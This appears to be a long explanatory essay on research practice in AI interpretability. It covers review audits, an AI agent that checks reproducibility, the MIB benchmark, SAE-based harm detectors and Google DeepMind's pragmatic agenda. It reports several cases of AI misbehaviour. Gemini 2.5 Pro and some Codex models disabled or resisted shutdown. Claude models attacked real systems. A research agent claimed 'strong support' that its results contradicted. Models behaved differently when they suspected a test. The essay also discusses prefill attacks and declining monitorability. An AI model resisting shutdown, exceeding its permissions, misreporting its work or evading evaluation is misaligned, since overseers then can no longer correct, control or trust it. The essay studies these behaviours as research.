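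Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers that reviewers had accepted. To claim that a component causes a behaviour, researchers have to make assumptions, for example that patching it doesn't activate a dormant backup. None of the ten papers had a section stating such assumptions. In five, the researchers treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without discussing what else the claim required. Only two papers clearly distinguished getting a good score from establishing a causal claim, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

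This audit is suggestive at best. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers, and one person rated them. Two people then rated thirty papers, but only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell whether the full papers had a section on assumptions. The ratings also look harsh. The IOI paper got no credit for attempts to disprove its claims, although Wang and colleagues had searched for their circuit's worst failures and published them.

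### Running the code behind the story

Reviewers usually read a paper without running its code. *The Story is Not the Science* introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that tests what they might miss. It reads a report, runs the code and fills in a checklist on whether the conclusions match the results, whether a fresh attempt reproduces them, and whether the finding holds for another model or new data.

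They applied it to 30 projects. An AI research agent produced twenty of them. Ten of those replicated known results, including IOI, modular addition and the greater-than circuit, and the other ten investigated open questions, such as how a model recognises misspelled words or why it struggles to write a given number of words. The remaining ten projects were human researchers' published repositories.

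| Problem | Projects affected |
|---|---|
| No adequate measure of statistical uncertainty | 24 of 30 |
| The code did not follow the plan | 7 of 30 |
| Important choices or conclusions lacked justification | 7 of 30 |
| The effect was too small to support the conclusion | 2 of 30 |

More than 90% of the projects also failed at least one reproducibility check. This sounds worse than it is, because some checks covered minor matters such as repeated blocks of code, and a project counted as failing a check if it failed in any one of three runs.

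In the most striking mismatch, a replication of IOI, the research agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. The researchers suspect that the agent had memorised the published result. In another project, knocking out the supposed circuit did less damage than knocking out random components (0.73 times as much).

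At least one mismatch made the results look worse rather than better. An agent studying acronyms calculated a correlation of 0.66 from the first 20 examples without mentioning that it had left out the rest. When MechEvalAgent used all the examples, the correlation was 0.72. Problems in the human repositories included missing code for some of the published experiments and a notebook that would not open. These problems make results harder to check, but they aren't evidence that anyone hid bad results.

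Human experts found 87 problems in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Its judgments agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions that could read only the report or could not run the code. But these restricted versions tended to give too many projects failing marks, so the experiment doesn't show that a good story fools reviewers who only read papers. The experts were three of the study's own researchers, and only one was assigned to each project.

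The study provides little evidence about career incentives, because AI agents, which have no careers, wrote two thirds of the reports. The agents may still have learned from published papers how such a report is supposed to end. MechEvalAgent also can't detect selective reporting, because it examines only the experiments in the repository. If the researcher with twenty attempts submitted working code for only the three good circuits, all three could pass.

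### No number for understanding

In most of machine learning, a method that doesn't work gets a bad score. The researcher Zach Furman argues that public benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, weed out bad ideas, so people who build models can move fast and get away with weak statistics. Interpretability researchers have picked up the same habits, but no benchmark measures whether a method has made a network's internals understandable. Furman thinks this is why several methods, including sparse autoencoders, attracted great enthusiasm and then disappointed people, though Furman later called that verdict on autoencoders a bit harsh.

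Furman's cautionary example comes from neuroscience. Researchers applied standard methods for studying brains to the 6502, an old computer chip whose design is completely known. They removed parts and recorded activity, and came up with plausible stories that did not explain how the chip works.

Without a score, reviewers have to judge whether an explanation is convincing, and tidy diagrams are usually more convincing than untidy ones. Even the compute measure for autoencoders doesn't test whether anyone understands the features.

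### Research without reviewers

Much influential interpretability research never goes through formal review. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that most mechanistic work before mid-2023 appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some researchers opposed wider publication because they thought it could help companies build more dangerous models. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* weighs this risk against the feedback researchers get from publishing. Anthropic still publishes its main interpretability papers on its own website.

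Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that studied language models in similar ways. The older one grew out of academic language research, while the newer one came largely from AI safety and called its work mechanistic. People came to use "mechanistic" for anything the newer community produced, whether or not it identified causes inside a model. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. As the newer community attracted money and students, researchers in the older one had good reason to adopt the label too.

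The separation hurt the research. By 2019, language researchers had found that poorly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. Bricken and colleagues did compare their features with those from a random network in 2023, but Méloux and colleagues still had to urge others to use such controls in 2025. Reviewers who knew the older literature might have insisted on these controls sooner.

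Work that skips peer review is still filtered in other ways. A forum post needs readers' votes to get noticed, and a company may prefer results that make its products look well understood. One lab can also influence what others study. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Anthropic's promising autoencoder results in 2023 led to a flurry of similar work.

On the other hand, failures are easier to publish when no reviewer has to find them novel. Google DeepMind announced its disappointing results with autoencoders in a blog post. Another post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports a failed attempt to repeat a finding that a model could identify a concept inserted into its activations. It adds that other researchers had partial success with large open models, which could detect that something was wrong but not identify it. Without the published failure, the finding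 would appear to hold more widely.

### Pressure in the other direction

Some reviewers challenge clean stories about small models. They may ask for results on a larger model or question whether a finding is useful. About a fifth of submissions to the workshop that Orgad and colleagues studied had at least one reviewer who questioned their usefulness. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) reports that interpretability researchers regularly meet scepticism and even dismissal, and urges them to study problems that matter instead of only toy problems that show off their methods. Such demands can lead researchers to more important tasks, but don't stop them from selecting results, for example by trying five larger models and reporting only the one that worked.

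Conference organisers have addressed selection more directly. In its *Reminder* (2025) to authors, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited replications, critiques and inconclusive results, and warned that it would reject papers that downplayed or omitted significant limitations. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, put attendance at over 600. NeurIPS, the large machine learning conference that hosted the workshop, also has a track for reproducibility studies that accepts confirmations, partial replications and failed replications.

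Researchers have little incentive to do replications, even when they have somewhere to publish them. Lan and colleagues note that checking small parts of other people's papers brings little prestige and competes with deadlines for new work. One researcher who rebuilt several earlier circuit experiments called the work slow and often poorly rewarded, and did it mostly because it also helped with a software library. zroe1 estimated that a junior researcher could check how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours. zroe1 also estimated that a small team could check most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year, and several readers offered money.

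### What a benchmark can fix

*MIB* is the most developed attempt at a common score for methods that find circuits. For a circuit *C* in a model *N*, it defines faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component knocked out. Researchers could make a method look good by choosing a convenient circuit size, so each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The benchmark then combines the results into two scores:

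CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here *k* is the share of connections in the circuit, from 0 to 1. CPR is higher when a method finds components that help the model do the task. CMD measures how far the circuits are from matching the model, so lower is better. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 at nearly every size and another's have 1.2, the second scores much higher on CPR, but both have a CMD of about 0.2. Using two metrics resolves an ambiguity in older scores, where a circuit that outperformed its model could be seen as either a success or a mistake.

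The scores are less suited to judging whether people can understand a circuit. Because *k* runs evenly from 0 to 1, half of the score comes from circuits with more than half of the connections, and about 1% comes from circuits with less than 1% of them, which are the only ones a person could hope to read.

*MIB* can still produce unwelcome results. In a second set of tests, on locating particular concepts in a model, sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. *MIB* also deliberately includes two tasks, out of four, that hardly anyone had studied, and warns that repeated work on the same tasks can produce progress that applies only to them.

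But *MIB* ranks methods and doesn't check what researchers find with them. A researcher could use the top-ranked method on twenty behaviours and still publish only three. The right answer is also hard to know. *MIB* includes one model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, which lets researchers check a method's answer directly. But Furman points out that if researchers train such a model realistically, they can't be sure which algorithm it learned, and if they force it to learn a particular one, it may not resemble a real model.

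### What reporting rules can fix

The simplest fix is for researchers to report their failures as well as their successes. Reporting that a method worked in three of twenty attempts is much more informative than showing only the three successful diagrams, although with so few attempts, the method's long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as an attempt, since they might spend an afternoon on one behaviour and a month on another. AI agents could make unreported failures more common by making it easy to try hundreds of behaviours, but they can also log every attempt.

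Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post negative and partial results and get credit for them. It would also track which claims depend on which evidence, so readers would learn when a result they rely on has failed. They admit it would need active users, which they don't have yet.

Lin and Liu propose that authors list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. They borrow this from economics, where authors commonly state such assumptions. The rule would help readers see how an explanation could be wrong, but an author who studied twenty circuits could follow it for three and never mention the other seventeen.

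Held-out prompts, which researchers don't use while developing an explanation, catch a different problem. *MIB* keeps a private test set whose IOI sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so an explanation that fits only certain names should fail there. But these sentences have the same basic form as the public ones, so they wouldn't have revealed what happens to the IOI circuit when a sentence also repeats Mary's name.

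Random baselines catch methods that find equally good explanations in untrained networks. They don't reveal how many trained networks or behaviours a researcher tried.

Researchers can publish a list of tasks before they start, so that they can't choose tasks after seeing the results. Mahale did something similar by planning the analysis of IOI circuits in advance. Requiring a list would be a poor rule for exploratory work, where people often don't know what they are looking for, but it makes sense when they claim that a method works in general. They could explore first and then test the method on a new list. Someone else should probably write that list, because a researcher who knows which tasks give clean answers can fill it with easy ones.

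## How should interpretability researchers choose what to study?

Researchers who report every failed search for a circuit show how often their method works, but they could still learn nothing about whether any model is dangerous, so they also have to decide what to use the method on.

Researchers can choose problems by tractability, picking ones that existing methods can probably solve, as Wang and colleagues did with indirect object identification. They can also choose by risk relevance, picking problems whose answers would affect what developers do about a dangerous model. Tractable problems give results sooner, and the results are easier to check, so researchers learn faster from their mistakes. But even a perfect account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names wouldn't show how a model hides a goal, because GPT-2 small presumably has no goal to hide.

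Choosing only by relevance can fail just as badly. Perhaps the most relevant question about a frontier model is whether it would act against its developers if it could get away with it. Nobody knows how to answer that directly, and a team could work on it for years without knowing whether it was making progress.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Progress can be hard to measure even on a problem that looks tractable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a slightly smaller error would let anyone do, so it tried using SAEs for something practical.

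In work reported in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared two kinds of detector for harmful requests, including requests disguised with a jailbreak. Both read activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. One was an ordinary linear probe, which can use every direction in the activations. The other could use only between one and 50 SAE features.

The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on prompts like those in its training data, because it had more freedom to fit them, and the SAE features to do better on unfamiliar prompts. Harmful and harmless examples often differ by accident, for instance in their punctuation, and a probe with access to everything can learn these accidental differences. The researchers hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would have to rely on the harm itself.

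The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 similar ones. They also used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including some with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a dangerous request followed by an instruction to repeat the text in capital letters. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one.

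| | Training prompts | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe's score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop when the probe reads an SAE's reconstruction | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| The same drop with an SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The linear probe was almost perfect throughout. No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts well. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on similar prompts. But they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

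One reason is that the SAE had discarded useful information. On unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe misranked at most about one pair in 1,000 using the real activations, but about one in 20 using the SAE's reconstruction. On familiar prompts the loss was barely noticeable, so testing only on those prompts would not have revealed it.

Smith and colleagues considered other explanations. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE might represent accidental differences as clearly as it represents harm. They were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have performed best.

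The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. The researchers had used SAE features to find that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they removed such differences before training the final probes. Otherwise the linear probe would presumably have learned to detect question marks.

One task can't settle how useful SAEs are, but other teams got similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAE probes didn't consistently beat simple methods, even in difficult conditions where they had expected an advantage. Simple methods could also find faults in datasets. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they add that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. Google DeepMind's team reduced its work on SAEs but kept using them for exploration, where researchers don't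 yet know what they are looking for.

### Starting from a safety problem

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, draws general advice from this experience. The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely. Neel Nanda, who runs it, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. He had come to think interpretability had a high chance of being a "medium big deal".

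The team recommends planning a project roughly as follows, here with evaluation awareness as the example:

1. Start with a way the work could make advanced AI safer. Developers need to know whether future models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims people want them to.
2. Pick a stepping-stone goal, which the team calls a North Star. In this case, it is to stop models from behaving differently when someone tests them.
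3. Choose a proxy task, a measurable task on present models that stands in for the goal. For example, take a model that behaves well because it suspects a test, and try to suppress that suspicion.
4. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. Develop something new only if these fail.

Success on a good proxy task should make researchers more confident that they are getting closer to the larger goal. Reconstruction error doesn't meet this standard because the team can't name a safety goal that it clearly serves. A proxy task can be a benchmark or a prediction that might turn out wrong, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from being deceptive.

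Simple methods have done surprisingly well. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness, the best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

In another case, Google DeepMind's researchers explained a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning and changing its instructions, without studying its activations. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. But its written reasoning included the assumption that it still had to finish the problems and, Nanda told Wiblin, sometimes a suspicion that the script was the real puzzle. When the researchers told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they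 ended the project. The explanation may not cover every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

The team also allows research driven by curiosity, but limits the time spent on it. Its researchers try to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. They then look for a proxy task to test their findings, and move on if they can't find one. They recommend extending the deadline no more than once.

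One such project compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. Their predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but couldn't identify when to do it. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

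The team advises against exploring toy models or GPT-2 small in this open-ended way, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that no frontier model shares. It doesn't rule out such projects but wants a more convincing safety goal and proxy task for them. One reader of the post defended looking first where the search is easiest, since you'll find the answer sooner if it happens to be there. I think that is sensible if you also decide in advance when to stop looking.

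### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main aims are now to monitor misalignment that models don't put into words and to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

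Claude models have attacked real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these attacks partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. As Lindsey points out, investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability researchers.

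Another reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has similar concerns. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer repeats a warning from AISI's May report, *Loss of Oversight*, that some of the most useful ways of monitoring models could become less effective as AI develops.

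When a model writes out less of its reasoning, researchers who rely on that writing have less evidence, even if the model isn't hiding anything. This weakens the case for always starting with the simplest method. The shutdown study was easy because Gemini wrote down why it was confused. If a future model behaved the same way without explaining itself, researchers would need another method, preferably one they had already developed. But a decline in written reasoning doesn't make activations any easier to interpret.

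### When the proxy becomes the target

Proxy tasks could become as convenient as IOI. Once researchers have a public model with a planted goal and published scores to beat, they may keep returning to it, as they did to GPT-2 small. The task would sound more relevant to safety, but researchers might still choose it because it is easy to work on.

Optimising for a measure tends to make it less reliable, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that strategically deceives people.

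Researchers who work on *unlearning* try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, then check whether it does worse on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget facts about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying individual neurons helped explain how. The danger may therefore have remained even though the test scores fell as intended. Nanda told Wiblin that the field should be renamed "knowledge suppression", because someone with full control of a model can break the suppression quite easily.

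People also disagree about which proxies are best. One reader of Google DeepMind's post argued that artificial models can be better proxies for future AI than present models are. The reader's example was the *prefill attack*, in which a researcher writes the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works on present models, which don't check for it, but a more capable model might detect it. Researchers could prepare for this by teaching a model about prefill attacks and testing whether they still work. Others in the discussion accepted such narrow tests but doubted that exploring artificial models freely would reveal much about real ones.

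The team recommends regularly asking how a method could do well on a proxy task without advancing the real goal, and changing the task when that happens. This is good advice, but researchers may be reluctant to follow it when their method outperforms others on the current task.

### Who wins a two-week contest

*Black-box* methods use only a model's outputs, so they are usually quick to try. A researcher who studies activations needs access to the weights, then has to record the activations and perhaps train a dictionary, while someone using a black-box method can just edit the prompt. If both have two weeks, the black-box researcher will often have the better result. The interpretability researcher then drops the project, although it might have worked after a year. If this happened often enough, nobody would develop the slower methods.

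Researchers could also end up with the disadvantages of both approaches. Studying a model's internals would still be laborious, but they could continue only if their results beat an easier method. They would have to choose a project that improved a score but taught nobody anything over one that revealed something important about how models work.

Google DeepMind says its goal is safety, not the survival of interpretability. It wants researchers to use whatever works, and to develop more complex methods once simple ones have failed on an important task. This is convincing as long as the methods that work best today will still work on the models people are worried about, but the decline in written reasoning is a reason to doubt that.

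A fairer comparison would withhold evidence that researchers may not have in future. To imitate an AI too advanced for people to understand, the team suggests letting only a weaker model, not the researchers, read a current model's outputs. Researchers could also hide the model's written reasoning. The shutdown study would have been much harder without it.

Even without such rules, black-box methods don't always work best. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents with a natural language autoencoder discovered a hidden objective more often than agents with other tools, though they usually failed. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. In both cases the investigators didn't know what they were looking for. Smith and colleagues could train a linear probe on thousands of labelled examples, which investigators can't collect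 for a goal they haven't thought of.

### Discoveries nobody planned

The deepest objection is that people can't predict which basic research will matter. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that asking how a project will help within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Ngo considers mechanistic interpretability one of only two areas of AI safety research that seem robustly good. He worries that pragmatic work will drift from understanding models towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

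Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. People can also easily remember Newton's mechanics and forget the years he spent on alchemy. Another commenter noted that curiosity had driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

The Google DeepMind team admits that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. Its post includes a good counterexample to its advice. Researchers working with Lindsey spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, and only then thought of practical tests, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. The team concedes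 that the project might have failed if the researchers had begun with a proxy task. But it thinks few researchers have the same advantages, which include early access to new frontier models and unusually good judgment about what to pursue.

Cammarata's work on neurons may be another example of basic research paying off late. It began with old puzzles about an image model and led to the claim that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, years of apparently impractical research have given safety researchers a new tool that takes few resources to use. But the work is too recent and too disputed to count as proof.

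How much more basic research the field needs also depends on how much it already has. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on that approach. Its companion page, *Other interpretability*, estimates 30 to 60 for a category that combines pragmatic work with several unrelated approaches. These rough figures suggest that Google DeepMind could be right about what the next researcher should do even if Ngo is right that somebody must do basic science.

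### Comparing two projects

Suppose a small team has to choose between finding the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete acronyms and testing whether a large open-weight model behaves worse when it detects no signs of a test.

| | Acronym circuit | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Low, since nobody fears acronyms | High, since it affects whether safety tests mean anything |
| Chance of a clear result | High | Low, since steering may have confusing side effects |
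| Checkability | High, since anyone can repeat it on a laptop | Low, since nobody knows the right answer |
| Transfer | Similar components may recur in larger models | The result may not hold for the next model, but others can reuse the procedure |

Some invented numbers show how these criteria interact. Say the acronym project has an 80% chance of a clear result, a clear result is right 90% of the time, and a right one has a 30% chance of holding for later models. For evaluation awareness, say the figures are 30%, 60% and 50%. The chances of a clear, correct and lasting result are then

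acronyms: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 22%

evaluation awareness: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9%

The evaluation-awareness project is the better choice if its answer would be more than 2.4 times as valuable as the alternative's. Most safety researchers would probably say it is far more valuable than that.

But this leaves out the harm a wrong answer can do. A wrong acronym circuit would waste a few people's time, but a wrong answer about evaluation awareness could lead a company to release a dangerous model. With these numbers, the second project has a 12% chance of producing a clear but wrong result (0.3 × 0.4) and a 9% chance of producing a correct and lasting one. If a wrong answer did as much harm as a lasting right answer did good, the team would do better not to run the project.

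The team should therefore try to make the result easier to check before giving up on the more relevant project. It could first train a smaller model to behave well only when there are signs of a test, then check whether its method reveals this planted behaviour. It should also compare its steering vector with random vectors of the same size.

Google DeepMind warns that a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, and so cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. To check for this, the team could add the same vector in conversations that don't look like tests. If the model starts behaving badly there too, the vector is probably causing it.

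The team also needs enough runs. If the steered model misbehaves 8% of the time, roughly the rate Anthropic found for Sonnet 4.5, the team has a 19% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 20 runs, but only a 1.5% chance in 50.

If these checks raised the chance that a clear result is correct from 60% to 85%, the chance of a correct and lasting result would rise to about 13%, and the chance of a wrong one would fall to 4.5%. Much of this improvement would come from work on a small model, but the team would have chosen that model because it resembles the dangerous case, and it would be useful even if its circuit were messy.
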